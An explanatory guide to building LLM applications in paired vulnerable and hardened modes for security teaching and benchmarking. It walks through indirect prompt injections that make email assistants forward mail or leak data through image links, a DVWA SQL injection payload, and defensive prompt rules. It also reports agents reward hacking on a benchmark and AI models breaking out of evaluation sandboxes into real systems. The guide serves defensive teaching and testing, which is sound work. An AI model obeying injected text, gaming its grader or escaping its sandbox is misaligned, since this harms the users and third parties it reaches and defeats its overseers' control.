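# Vulnerable and Hardened Modes of LLM Applications for Security Training and Benchmarking

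## Why one application is built in a vulnerable and a hardened mode

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts the text that comes next. An LLM application is software built around an LLM, such as a support chatbot, an assistant that summarises email, or a tool that scores CVs for a recruiter. The software passes the user's words and other material to the model, then uses what the model writes. It may only show a reply on a screen, but it may also send a message, change a record or pay a refund, and most of the danger comes from actions like these.

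Security researchers and teachers study attacks on LLM applications by building one application in two or more modes. In the vulnerable mode, they deliberately leave in or add known weaknesses. In the hardened mode, they switch on one or more defences and keep everything else the same. They then run the same attacks against each mode. A testbed consists of the application in all its modes, together with its attacks, ordinary tasks, simulated data and scoring.

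### One request from start to finish

An email assistant shows the parts well. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, security guidance from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), uses one as an example. Suppose the user types "Summarise this morning's messages".

1. The application's code opens the prompt with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Users normally never see it.
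2. The code adds the user input, here the typed request.
3. The model has no mailbox of its own to look in. It does have a list of tools, which are functions the developer lets it call, and it writes out a request to use the one that reads mail. The application's code picks up the request and runs it.
4. The tool logs in to the mail server with an account that carries certain permissions: read only, perhaps, or read, send and delete. The mail server enforces them.
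5. The messages come back as text. They are the retrieved documents in this case, and the code adds them to the prompt and calls the model again.
6. The model writes a summary. Output handling is whatever the code does with that summary next, such as displaying it as plain text, rendering it as a web page or passing it to another program.

This application is also an agent, because the model chooses an action and carries it out through a tool. A builder can leave a weakness or place a defence at any of the six steps. The model performs only two of them, requesting the tool and writing the summary, and ordinary code performs the other four.

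### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types that text into the application. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* describes an attacker who tells a customer support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, query private data and send emails.

An indirect prompt injection is placed in material that the application reads. In OWASP's email example, the developer needed a tool that reads messages but chose one that can also send them. An attacker who has the user's email address, but no access to the assistant, sends the user an email with instructions for the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. When the user asks for a summary, the application puts this email into the prompt along with the others,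 the model outputs a call to the send function, and the code runs it like any other call.

Output handling can leak data to an attacker even when no tool can send anything. OWASP describes a user who asks for a summary of a web page containing hidden instructions. The instructions lead the model to insert an image into its answer, with an address on the attacker's server. If the application renders the answer as a web page, the user's browser requests the image automatically, and the attacker receives any part of the conversation that the model included in the address.

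Both forms work for the same reason, which David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). Developers join their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, then treat the reply as if a firm boundary had separated the two, but the model has no such boundary. The software cuts the whole prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Developers add markers that label the system prompt, the user's turn and the retrieved text, and they train models to give the developer's text priority, which helps. But the markers are also input, so they make some continuations more likely without ruling any out.

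### The original in web security

The paired design comes from training applications for an older kind of injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and SQL injection has been around for nearly 30 years. Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA) is a small website whose developers deliberately included this flaw and many others. A setting switches the whole site between four security levels: low, medium, high and impossible.

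In DVWA's *SQL Injection* exercise the database holds five users, and the learner's task is to steal their passwords. A page asks for a user's number and looks up the name. At the low level the code pastes whatever the visitor typed into the middle of a query:

`SELECT first_name, last_name FROM users WHERE user_id = '$id'`

If someone enters 3, the page shows user 3. If they enter `1' OR '1'='1` instead, the quotation mark after the first 1 closes the value early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. The condition is then true for every row, and the page lists every user. A slightly longer input adds a second query that fetches the passwords.

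The medium level tries to fix this by escaping quotation marks in the input. However, the query no longer has quotation marks around the value, so an attacker can write extra SQL straight after the number without closing a quotation. The medium level also replaces the text box with a drop-down list, which ch3ngo bypasses in *SQLi DVWA Walkthrough* by editing the request after it leaves the browser. DVWA's developers describe medium as an example of bad security practice, and high as a mixture of harder or alternative bad practices. In this exercise, the high level takes its input through the visitor's session and is still open to attack.

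DVWA's *Security Levels* notes that the impossible level uses prepared statements, also called parameterised queries. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder where the value belongs and supplies the value separately. The database takes commands only from the query, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a value to compare with the `user_id` column. The input that listed everyone at the low level now matches no one.

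### What has an exact repair and what does not

A parameterised query blocks every malicious value, including those nobody has thought of yet, because SQL itself separates commands from values. David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent, since the model has no internal distinction between instructions and data. Training a model to prefer the developer's text, marking untrusted text and running a detector over the input all try to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it. He is especially wary of blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

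He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. His argument rests on how current models work, so it doesn't prove anything about future ones, but it is still the right assumption for somebody building a testbed now. Under that assumption, a defence inside the model lowers the odds of a successful attack by an amount that can only be found by measuring it.

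Developers can limit the harm from an attack through the code around the model. Security engineers call a privileged program a confused deputy when an attacker tricks it into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. David C calls an LLM an inherently confusable deputy and advises limiting what it can do. In the email assistant, the developer can easily do this by replacing the tool with a read-only one and giving it an account that the mail server does not allow to send. The attacker's email may still cause the model to request that the inbox be forwarded, but the server will reject the request. OWASP lists similar measures, including a database account that can read one table and write to none, a person's approval before any high-impact action, and an authorisation check in the receiving system, so that permissions do not depend on the model's output. A reviewer can read these rules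 and work out what they permit.

Exact repairs solve fewer problems than they may seem to. A hostile email can still make a read-only assistant give its user a false summary. And an assistant that answers mail must be able to send it. For that situation, David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose material it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more power than the stranger. The rule is attractive, but it removes some of what people want from an email assistant.

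Unlike DVWA, the hardened mode of an LLM application usually mixes two sorts of defence. A student can compare the source code of DVWA's low and impossible levels and see that the vulnerability has been fixed. Comparing two system prompts shows very little about whether the hardened one works, so somebody has to run the attacks to find out.

### Four reasons for building the pair

Building one application in both modes allows a controlled comparison. If fewer attacks get past one team's filtered chatbot than another team's unfiltered one, the filter may be the reason, but the chatbots probably also differ in their model, system prompt, tools and data, any of which could explain the gap. When two modes of the same application differ only in the filter, testers can attribute a difference in results to it, provided they run enough attempts to allow for the randomness in the model's replies.

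The vulnerable mode also gives people something they may lawfully attack. Breaking into somebody else's chatbot without permission can be a crime, even if the motive is educational. Kali Linux's *dvwa*, which describes the DVWA package in an operating system made for security testing, lists practice in a legal environment as the package's first aim. AIGoat and other projects have since extended the idea to LLM applications.

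Learners can also read the repair itself. DVWA keeps a separate source file for each security level of each exercise, and a button on the page displays it. U.S. Cyber Range's *Laboratory Exercise E3 SQL Injection* (2026) has students retry their attacks at the medium level and then examine what changed in the code. In an LLM application, the important change may be a single line in a permissions file.

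Finally, builders know which weaknesses they put in, so they can check whether a testing tool finds them. The documented list of weaknesses may be incomplete, though. DVWA deliberately includes undocumented flaws too, so an unexpected finding there is not necessarily a false alarm.

### What "hardened" means

A "hardened" mode has certain defences turned on, whether or not they work. DVWA's medium level is hardened by this definition, but anyone who notices the missing quotation marks in its SQL query can still exploit it.

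DVWA's "impossible" level is not guaranteed to withstand every attack, although its settings page says it should be secure against all vulnerabilities. DVWA's *Security Levels* makes the safer, narrower claim that the name indicates correct practice, which defeats the traditional attacks. Researchers at the security firm Searchlight Cyber found that PDO, a widely used component for accessing databases from PHP, can misread a prepared statement. In several scenarios, an attacker can exploit this to inject SQL despite the prepared statement. If even prepared statements have exceptions, a hardened LLM application deserves no more trust than its test results support.

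### The OWASP list and its changing numbers

Many labs label their exercises with risk numbers from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list first published in 2023. A number can refer to different risks in different editions, so each label applies only to one edition. Students can use a label such as "LLM06" to learn which kind of weakness to look for, and teachers can use the labels to see which kinds a course has missed.

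OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August 2026 and announces "updated rankings", which changed the risks' numbers. For example, Excessive Agency is the risk that an application gives its model more tools, permissions or independence than the job needs. OWASP's 2025 page labels it LLM06:2025, but in the September announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity places it at number three. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new edition kept all ten categories, moved eight of them and renamed one, from System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* matches the old numbers to the new.

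| Risk (2026 name) | 2025 | 2026 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | Input changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intent |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | LLM02 | The application reveals private or confidential data |
| Excessive Agency | LLM06 | LLM03 | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs |
| Supply Chain | LLM03 | LLM04 | A bought-in model, library or dataset has a flaw |
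| Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 | LLM05 | An attacker tampers with the data behind the model |
| Unbounded Consumption | LLM10 | LLM06 | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or blocks the service |
| Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM07 | People or programs rely on false output |
| Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07 | LLM08 | Users can read back the system prompt or other hidden text |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 | LLM09 | The index that finds relevant documents has a flaw |
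| Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | LLM10 | Other software trusts the model's output unchecked |

A student who looks up an older lab's "LLM06" in the current list will read about runaway costs, when the exercise is about an agent with too many permissions. Giving the year along with the number, as OWASP does, avoids the mix-up. DVWA's level names can cause similar confusion. Before version 1.9 the secure level was called "high", so an old walkthrough of "high" describes what is now "impossible".

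A place on the list also doesn't measure how often an attack happens. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clear cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the incident count cannot confirm it, and prompt injection's first place rests largely on practitioners' judgement.

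## Building the two modes

An online shop's chat assistant makes a good testbed. It looks up customers' orders, issues refunds and answers questions from a document store containing the returns policy, product pages and customer reviews. The builder invents the documents, customers, orders and money.

Attackers can reach such an assistant through the shop's own data. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Lynch (2025) shows an indirect prompt injection in a product catalogue that leads the model to send anyone who asks about one product to the attacker's website. In the shop assistant, a similar injection could also trigger a tool that pays out money.

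### The request path in both modes

Suppose a customer logs in, writes that her kettle leaks and asks for a refund. Her request goes through the same six steps in either mode.

| Step | Vulnerable mode | Hardened mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The message arrives | Code passes it on unchanged | An input filter checks it and may return a refusal |
| 2. Code builds the prompt | The system prompt describes the job | The system prompt adds rules about text from customers and documents |
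| 3. Code finds relevant documents | It pastes the passages straight in | It puts markers around them and labels them as reference material |
| 4. The model requests an order | The tool returns any order | The tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders |
| 5. The model requests a refund | The payment service pays any amount on any order | The service checks the owner, price and date, and holds large refunds for a member of staff |
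| 6. The model writes a reply | The browser renders it as a web page | A filter masks card numbers and the browser shows plain text |

Everything outside the table, including the model, has to stay the same. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the builder should record the exact version. The model is also easy to change by accident. The setup guide for AIGoat, a practice shop with an AI assistant, suggests that people with slow computers replace its usual model, Mistral, with the smaller TinyLlama. The advice is sensible, but students who run different models can't compare their results.

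Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the model's predictions. The best known is temperature, and raising it makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often. If the hardened mode runs at a lower temperature, its replies may look steadier for that reason alone.

Both modes also need the same documents and orders, which the builder should reset before each run. In AIGoat, a student who adds a poisoned document must press a button to copy it into the search index and then turn on document search in the chat window. If she forgets either step after a reset, the attack fails because the poisoned text never reached the model, but the defence appears to have stopped it.

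The model should have the same two tools in both modes, one for orders and one for refunds, with the same names and descriptions. The hardened mode limits what the refund tool will do when the model calls it. Removing the tool is another defence, and it needs its own switch.

Finally, the tasks in the two modes must match. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives AI agents jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs, and records how often they exploit the grading instead of doing the work. When Thaman made the honest work harder but left the same exploits available, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. OpenAI's o3, for example, used an exploit in 19.6% of the harder runs, up from 11.8%. A builder who gives one mode easier tasks could see a difference that large between the modes even without any defence.

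### Three ways to switch

LLMSec Demo, a tool for conference demonstrations, uses paired endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests). According to *Introducing LLMSec Demo*, every vulnerable feature has one endpoint ending in `/vuln` and another ending in `/defended`. A test script can send the same message to both, and the address in the log shows which mode replied. But the developer has to maintain two versions of the code, and if she improves the document search in only one, the modes will differ in a way she didn't intend. The vulnerable endpoint is also always on, so the whole server has to stay off open networks.

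The AI Security Consortium's *AIGoat* has a level selector like DVWA's. A toggle in the navigation bar sets the defences to L0 (vulnerable), L1 (hardened) or L2 (guardrailed). In *Getting Started with AI Goat*, Mohammad tells new users to get an attack working at L0 and then repeat it at L1 and L2.

With a selector, the levels can share most of their code, so a bug fix applies to all of them. But people forget which level is set, and if a server keeps one level for everybody, a student who switches to L2 changes the target for the rest of the class. The logs are then of little use unless every line records the level.

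OpenA2A's *damn-vulnerable-ai-agent* (DVAA) runs separate agents side by side. SecureBot is hardened, HelperBot is weak, and LegacyBot has every vulnerability turned on. After an attack, the dashboard offers a command that sends the same text to SecureBot. In OpenA2A's published results for a set of seven attacks, 0% succeeded against SecureBot, 14% against HelperBot and 86% against LegacyBot, consistent with zero, one and six successful attacks.

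This makes a vivid demonstration, but the three agents may differ in more than their defences. OpenA2A describes SecureBot as having a minimal attack surface, which suggests that it also has less to attack. The percentages can't distinguish attacks that SecureBot blocks from attacks that fail because it lacks the feature they target.

OpenA2A later added pairs that make a better comparison. In one pair, RAGBot answers questions from documents. RAGBot-AIM runs the same code, but AIM, OpenA2A's own access-control software, checks its tool calls against a list of permitted actions. The package had no such pairs in version 0.8.2 and has three in version 0.9.2.

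For the shop assistant, the best choice is probably a selector with a separate switch for each defence and a log of every change to the switches. The builder can still put a pair of endpoints in front of the selector for demonstrations.

### What each defence does to a message

A customer may get the same refusal whether a filter blocked her message or the model declined it. To tell these cases apart, the builder has to know what each defence does to a message.

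Mohammad's *AIGoat*, a guide on the project's website, describes four components at L1. An input validator removes phrases known from earlier injections, so the model may receive an edited message. An intent classifier labels the message as benign or malicious. It checks for injections, attempts to extract the system prompt, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), social engineering and requests designed to waste resources. A policy engine applies business rules. An output moderator then strips web-page code from the reply, masks card numbers, removes email addresses and cuts off very long answers.

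L2 uses NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia. If a message matches one of its input rules, the user gets a prewritten refusal and the model never receives the message. Output rules check the replies for personal data, leaked prompt text, web-page code and invented facts.

In the AI Security Consortium's diagram of the system, these rules replace the four L1 components rather than adding to them. If fewer attacks succeed at L2 than at L1, the L2 defences worked better than the L1 defences, but the comparison does not measure what guardrails would add to L1.

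LLMSec Demo's defended chat endpoint first searches the message for injection patterns. If it finds one, it returns a "blocked" result with a reason. Otherwise, it cuts the message to 2,000 characters and puts it below a set of rules. One rule tells the model never to reveal its system prompt. Another tells it to ignore any instructions in the user's input. A model that followed this second rule literally would be useless to the shop's customers, because ordinary requests such as "Find my order" are also instructions.

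AIM acts later, after the model has requested an action. In OpenA2A's demonstration, a poisoned document leads both RAGBot and RAGBot-AIM to request a tool call that would send data out. The code runs RAGBot's call and the data leaves. AIM blocks the call from RAGBot-AIM because that agent's list allows it only to read documents and reply in the chat. OpenA2A claims only that AIM blocked one outbound action, and notes that RAGBot-AIM can still leak data in its chat replies.

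### Where to put the weakness

The system prompt is the easiest place to make the two modes differ. When HelperBot runs with a real model, its prompt contains an instruction to share its instructions openly and a fake API key (a password one program uses to access another). Praxen's *HelperBot Analysis Report* (2026), the output of a tool that compares an agent's code with its stated policy, lists both. A student can repair the prompt by deleting that sentence and the key. Deleting the key ensures that the model can't reveal it, whereas telling the model to keep its instructions private only makes a leak less likely.

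A builder can also leave a gap in a filter. If the shop's filter checks customers' messages but not the retrieved documents, it will miss every injection in a product review. Learners tend to overlook this gap because the filter seems to work whenever they type an attack themselves.

Weaknesses in ordinary code and permissions usually have exact fixes. For example, the shop's order tool might accept any order number, or its payment account might have no upper limit. In one AIGoat lab, the student gets the chatbot to write a script that runs in the browser. Showing replies as plain text would prevent the script from running.

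Builders can also put the weakness in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's predictions. OWASP's *Basileak* is a version of the openly available model Falcon 7B, trained further to give in to twelve kinds of manipulation, including false urgency, claims of authority and requests for a summary. Players work through six stages, and the model may repeat a fixed refusal up to three times before it complies. OWASP reports a score of 74.5 out of 100 on a test of 50 prompts. A higher score means the model is less secure, because players can exploit it more reliably.

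A builder cannot switch off a weakness in a model's weights. To harden an application built on Basileak, she can use a different model, but then the vulnerable and hardened modes run on different models. She can also keep Basileak and put defences around it. Keeping Basileak is a fair way to test a limit on refunds, which should hold however badly the model behaves, but it is probably a poor way to test a system prompt, because Basileak's developers trained it to give in.

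AIGoat imitates a compromised model without training one. In its supply-chain lab, the hidden triggers are written in a Modelfile, the configuration file that the program Ollama uses to set up a model on a user's computer. Students can open this file and find the triggers, which they could not do if the triggers had been trained into the model's weights.

### Checking what a lab contains

Mohammad's guide claims that AIGoat covers all ten categories in the OWASP list, but its table of labs has only seven, omitting supply chain, excessive agency and unbounded consumption. The AI Security Consortium's *What is AI Goat?* has the same contradiction. It gives seven categories when describing the labs but "all 10" when comparing AIGoat with other platforms.

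By June 2026, the README in the project's repository, the page that introduces the code, listed at least one lab for every category, using OWASP's 2025 numbering. Mohammad's guide gives a total of nine labs, but the rows of its table add up to 17. The README has the same problem, with a stated total of 17 and rows that add up to 21. The developers seem to add labs faster than they update the totals.

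A category in the table may also cover less than its name suggests. In AIGoat's excessive-agency lab, the student persuades an assistant to confirm refunds and data exports that it should not allow. But the README's architecture diagram shows no component that carries out these actions for the model, so the refund may be only text in the chat. Students can still learn how to talk a model into agreeing, but they can't test a limit on the payment service if no payment takes place.

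HelperBot's developers declare tools for reading files, writing files and searching the web, but Praxen found that the chat code never runs any of them. Anyone choosing a lab can test whether its tools run by requesting an action and then looking for the change in the file or order.

### Scripted and live targets

Some labs can run without a language model. LLMSec Demo has simulated responses for offline demonstrations, and DVAA can run with a simulated model. HelperBot's scripted replies depend on keywords. If a message contains "ignore", the code marks the attack as successful and returns a fixed sentence accepting the new instructions. If it contains "remember" or "agreed", the code returns a sentence confirming an earlier conversation, even if there wasn't one.

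Under these rules, a customer's "Please ignore my last email" counts as a successful attack, while an injection reworded to avoid the trigger words counts as a failed one. A scripted target therefore can't show how much an attack's wording matters or how often the attack would work on a real model. It also can't test a hardened system prompt, because the script picks its reply without using the prompt, so a student who improved the shop assistant's instructions would see no change in its replies.

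OpenA2A publishes its figures of 0%, 14% and 86% without naming a model. If the figures come from scripted replies, they reflect rules that the developers wrote, and a new model would not change the figures.

Scripted targets are good for testing ordinary code. The builder can make the script request a forbidden refund every time and check that the payment service rejects it every time, whereas a live model might make that request only once in a hundred attempts. OpenA2A calls its comparison of RAGBot and RAGBot-AIM deterministic, meaning it gives the same result on every run. That suits a test of AIM's permission check, but it doesn't show how often a real model would request the forbidden call.

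Live models are also slow on cheap hardware. AIGoat's assistant takes 10 to 30 seconds to reply on a computer without a graphics processor, and 1 to 3 seconds with one. A test with 100 attacks, repeated ten times in each of two modes, needs 2,000 replies, which would take about 6 to 17 hours without a graphics processor. It makes sense to debug the test with scripted replies first, then run it on the live model overnight. The builder should label every result as scripted or live, since the two can look identical in a log.

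### How weak the vulnerable mode should be

A builder can make almost any defence look good by making the vulnerable mode bad enough. Suppose the shop assistant's system prompt contains the supplier's password and an instruction to withhold nothing. Most attacks will get the password, and deleting it from the prompt will stop them all. This is a good first lesson in security, but unless real shops build assistants like this, it shows little about how much they would gain from hardening them.

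Thaman avoided this problem by copying common practice. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark's baseline environment, the grading scripts are in the same workspace as the agent's files, extra data about the task is stored beside the input, and nothing strictly separates the folders. Thaman points out that agents can also read test files in SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark.

The hardened environment varies the intermediate results, verifies each step, protects the grading files and removes data that the task doesn't need. In one task, an agent has to find certain ID numbers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. An o3 agent used only two calls, because it found a file that listed the answers and copied them. When the hardened environment removed that file, the agent searched the log as intended.

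Across all models and tasks, hardening cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Thaman interprets the difference as the gap between common practice and achievable best practice, which is much more useful than a comparison with a deliberately weakened baseline. This interpretation depends on the baseline being typical.

Thaman states that the baseline contains no seeded exploits, but also describes decoys that the software generates for the baseline and a decoy folder that the hardened environment removes. These statements are hard to reconcile. If an agent could exploit anything in the decoys, part of the 6.5% comes from them, and the gap is larger than common practice alone would produce.

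Seeded flaws are still the better choice for some jobs. A teacher needs an attack that works in front of a class, and someone checking a scanning tool needs to know which flaws it should find. An application that copies common practice guarantees neither, because the planned attack may fail and the application may contain flaws that its builder never noticed.

A builder who wants both to teach and to measure can keep three modes. In the shop assistant, these would be a vulnerable mode with seeded flaws, a baseline mode that follows the sample code developers commonly start from, and a hardened mode. Any claim about the benefit of hardening should come from comparing the baseline and hardened modes. Recording where each weakness came from also helps readers judge whether the baseline is typical.

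### When three things change at once

Suppose the shop's hardened mode adds an input filter, a stricter system prompt and an ownership check in the payment service, all together. The tester runs 100 attacks, and each tries to get a refund on another customer's order. In the vulnerable mode, 60 succeed. In the hardened mode, none do. (These numbers are invented.)

The logs from the hardened mode seem to show how this happened. The filter stopped 70 attacks. The other 30 reached the model, which requested a refund in six cases, and the payment service rejected all six because the orders belonged to other people. One could conclude that the filter provided most of the protection.

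But the ownership check alone would have produced the same result. Every attack targeted somebody else's order, so the payment service would have refused all 60 requests that succeeded in the vulnerable mode. The filter stopped 70 attacks, but none of them would have led to a refund with the check in place. The filter may also have blocked real customers, which the attack results don't measure.

The effect of the new system prompt is even harder to judge. The model requested a refund in 60 of 100 cases under the old prompt and in 6 of 30 (20%) under the new one. But the 30 attacks that got past the filter are not a fair sample of the original 100, because the filter probably caught the most obvious injections. If those also work best on the model, the rate would have fallen even under the old prompt.

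The result also doesn't carry over to other attacks. An attacker might use an injection to get a refund on his own recent order when nothing is wrong with the goods. The owner, price and date are all correct, so the payment service issues the refund. Only the filter and the prompt could stop him, and the test provides very little evidence about either.

Existing labs have this problem too. AIGoat keeps a separate system prompt for each level, so moving from L0 to L1 changes the prompt and the filters together. LLMSec Demo's defended endpoint changes the filter, the maximum message length and the prompt. Both labs are adequate for showing a class that defences can make a difference. But *Red-Team Your Own LLM API* (2026), a course lab in which students build a weak service and then harden it, also requires them to prove which defence stopped each attack.

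To do that, the builder needs separate switches. Thaman built the benchmark's four defences this way and ran each one alone as well as all four together. The most effective single defence reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 3.8%, while all four together reduced it to 0.8%. The shop assistant's three switches give eight combinations, including all off and all on.

Before running any attacks, the builder should turn off all the switches in the hardened mode and check that it matches the vulnerable mode. OpenA2A does this for RAGBot-AIM, whose protected agent behaves exactly like the unprotected one when AIM's enforcement is off. A live model's replies vary from run to run, so for the shop assistant the builder should check that the prompts match character for character and that the order and payment tools accept and refuse the same requests. Any remaining difference comes from something without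 a switch, and the builder needs to find it before testing the defences.

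## Keeping the vulnerable mode away from real systems

The shop assistant's customers and money are invented, but it runs on a real computer with a network connection and often a password for a paid model or a cloud account. An intruder who finds it online may be able to use its flaws to take over that computer and then access anything the computer can reach.

### Training applications left on the internet

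This has already happened with older practice targets. Pentera's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2026) describes a routine security check in which a researcher found Hackazon, a deliberately vulnerable web application, running among a client's live systems. A flaw in its file upload let the researcher run code on the server and obtain temporary credentials with administrator rights in the client's cloud account.

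To find more, Pentera then chose ten well-known training applications, including DVWA, and noted features that identify each one, such as the page title and browser tab icon. It searched for these features on Shodan and Censys, two search engines that index machines on the public internet, and got more than 10,000 results. After removing duplicates, dead addresses and decoys, it was left with 1,926 live, vulnerable applications on 1,626 servers.

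Of those servers, 974 ran on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, and Pentera tried to break into only these. It obtained credentials for 109 different cloud identities. Many of these identities could read a company's stored files and passwords or create and destroy servers, and some had full control of the account. Attackers had already left files on around 20% of the 616 DVWA instances, and Help Net Security's *Exposed training apps are showing up in active cloud attacks* (2026) reports that the most common was a program that mines cryptocurrency at the owner's expense.

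Pentera sells software that tests companies' defences, so it gains when readers worry about exposed systems. In its press release, Pentera (2026) applies the 20% figure to all the exposed environments, although the report gives it only for DVWA. The figure of 109 counts identities, so it doesn't show what share of the servers led to a cloud account. Because Pentera searched only for exposed applications, its results don't show how many labs are safely closed off. But in the report, Pentera names Cloudflare, F5 and Palo Alto Networks among the owners of exposed applications, and says that each fixed the problem after Pentera reported it. A university department could probably make the same mistake as these security companies.

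### Public exposure

The simplest protection is to let the application accept connections only from the computer it runs on. If students need to reach it from their own computers, the builder can put it on a private network with a separate login for each student. She should also change every default password. In Pentera's study, 334 of the 616 DVWA instances still accepted "admin" and "password".

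An LLM application has more components to close off than DVWA does. Besides the chat page, it may include a model server, a document store, a dashboard and a gateway, which forwards requests to model providers and holds the keys for them. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted 3,074 exposed gateways running the LiteLLM software, of which 294 accepted the example administrator key. This gave access to the providers' keys.

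To test the protection, the builder connects a laptop to the internet through a mobile phone and tries the address of each of these programs. Every attempt must fail. A test from a nearby computer proves little, because that computer may be on the same private network.

### Live credentials

A shop assistant that uses a hosted model needs one real secret, the API key through which its model use is billed. Thieves want such keys to use the models themselves. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit.

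The builder can keep the key in a relay, a small program on a separate machine. The application sends its prompts to the relay, which adds the key and passes them to the provider. An intruder who takes over the application can still run up a bill while connected, but can't steal the key. A low spending limit caps the bill. Running a model on the testbed's own hardware removes the need for a key.

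Every other credential should be fake, including the payment password and any supplier's key that the builder plants for students to find. She should generate these credentials at random rather than reuse old ones, because a key that somebody believes is cancelled may still work. Unique fakes can also serve as canaries when she scores the attacks.

She should search the application's files, settings and logs to confirm that the real key does not appear in them. She should also briefly set the spending limit to almost nothing and check that the relay or the provider starts refusing requests.

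### Over-broad cloud roles

Cloud providers let programs on a rented server request temporary credentials from an internal address called the metadata service. The credentials carry the permissions of the role attached to the server. Ordinary software therefore needs no stored password, but an intruder who can run code on the server can make the same request. Pentera collected its 109 identities this way.

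Builders can attach a powerful role to a server without choosing to. On Google Cloud, a server gets a default account if its owner doesn't specify one. Pentera used a default account on a server running a training application to gain read access to hundreds of Cloudflare's storage areas, though it says it opened none of them.

The testbed's server should have no role, and it should run in a cloud account that contains nothing else, to limit the damage if the server does end up with a role. Pentera gained full control of a Palo Alto Networks account, but according to the company it was an isolated training account with no sensitive data, which is how a lab account should be set up.

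The builder then queries the metadata service from inside the server and should receive no credentials. If the platform requires the server to have a role, she uses that role to try to list the organisation's stored files, and the provider must deny the request.

### Outbound connections

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into three outside organisations from test environments that should have been offline. In one case they reached several hundred rows of live data, and in another they ran harmful code on 15 real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident from January. OpenAI (2026) reported that in a similar test one of its models exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target.

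The incidents show how isolation can fail without anybody noticing. The testers told the models in the prompts that there was no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that supplied the environments, knew this was false. Anthropic found out in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. The two victims it could initially reach hadn't noticed either. The incidents don't show that a classroom chatbot would attack anyone, because in these evaluations the testers had instructed the models to break into simulated targets and had reduced the usual safeguards.

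The separate disclosures are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated ones would be. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same problem in one evaluation scenario. Anthropic now faults its models' behaviour more than it did at first, but still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

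Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its new rules for cyber evaluations allow a connection only to the model's API by default, and require testers to verify this restriction before every evaluation. A teacher can easily adopt both rules.

Many labs run in containers, which keep a program and its files apart from the rest of the computer. *Designing a Malware Analysis Lab With REMnux*, a guide to studying malicious software, notes that a container has internet access by default. For virtual machines (simulated computers running on a real one), it suggests a host-only network, where the machines can reach each other but not the internet. The real computer is normally connected to this network too, so the builder should block incoming traffic from the lab or remove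 that connection.

A closed network can also stop the attack students are meant to study, because stolen data has no server to reach. The REMnux guide solves the same problem with a fake DNS, the service that turns site names into network addresses. It answers every lookup with the address of a lab machine that runs simulated services. In the shop testbed, a leaked card number would arrive at an invented attacker's server, where the builder could record it. She should use names ending in `.test` or `.invalid` for invented sites and email addresses. Internet standards reserve these endings, so no real site can share the names.

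To test the barrier, she tries to connect from inside the testbed to an outside website, first by name and then by IP address. She needs the second attempt because a lab can break name lookups and still leave the route open. Neither attempt must reach the site. If the lab uses fake DNS, the first attempt will get a reply, and she has to check that it came from the lab's machine. The same connections must succeed from an ordinary computer, because otherwise the website may be down.

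She should repeat the test in the students' browser. A leak through an image address happens in the browser, so a barrier around the server alone won't stop it. The safest arrangement is a browser on a virtual machine inside the lab.

An application that uses a hosted model still needs one open network connection to reach it, and that connection needs guarding too. SC Media reports that in the separate Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated evaluation through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied software packages. The shop's relay should therefore accept only requests to the chosen model and reject any that turn on web search or other tools run by the provider.

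### What an earlier attack leaves behind

A poisoned product review can stay in the document store after a lesson and affect the next class. Deleting it from the store may leave a copy in the search index. Chat histories and changed orders can also persist.

A real intruder may leave something much harder to remove. On some DVWA servers, Pentera found a script that restored itself from a backup when deleted and ran as two processes, each of which restarted the other if it stopped. Deleting suspicious files one by one is a poor way to clean such a machine, so the builder should destroy it and make a new one from a copy saved before any attack.

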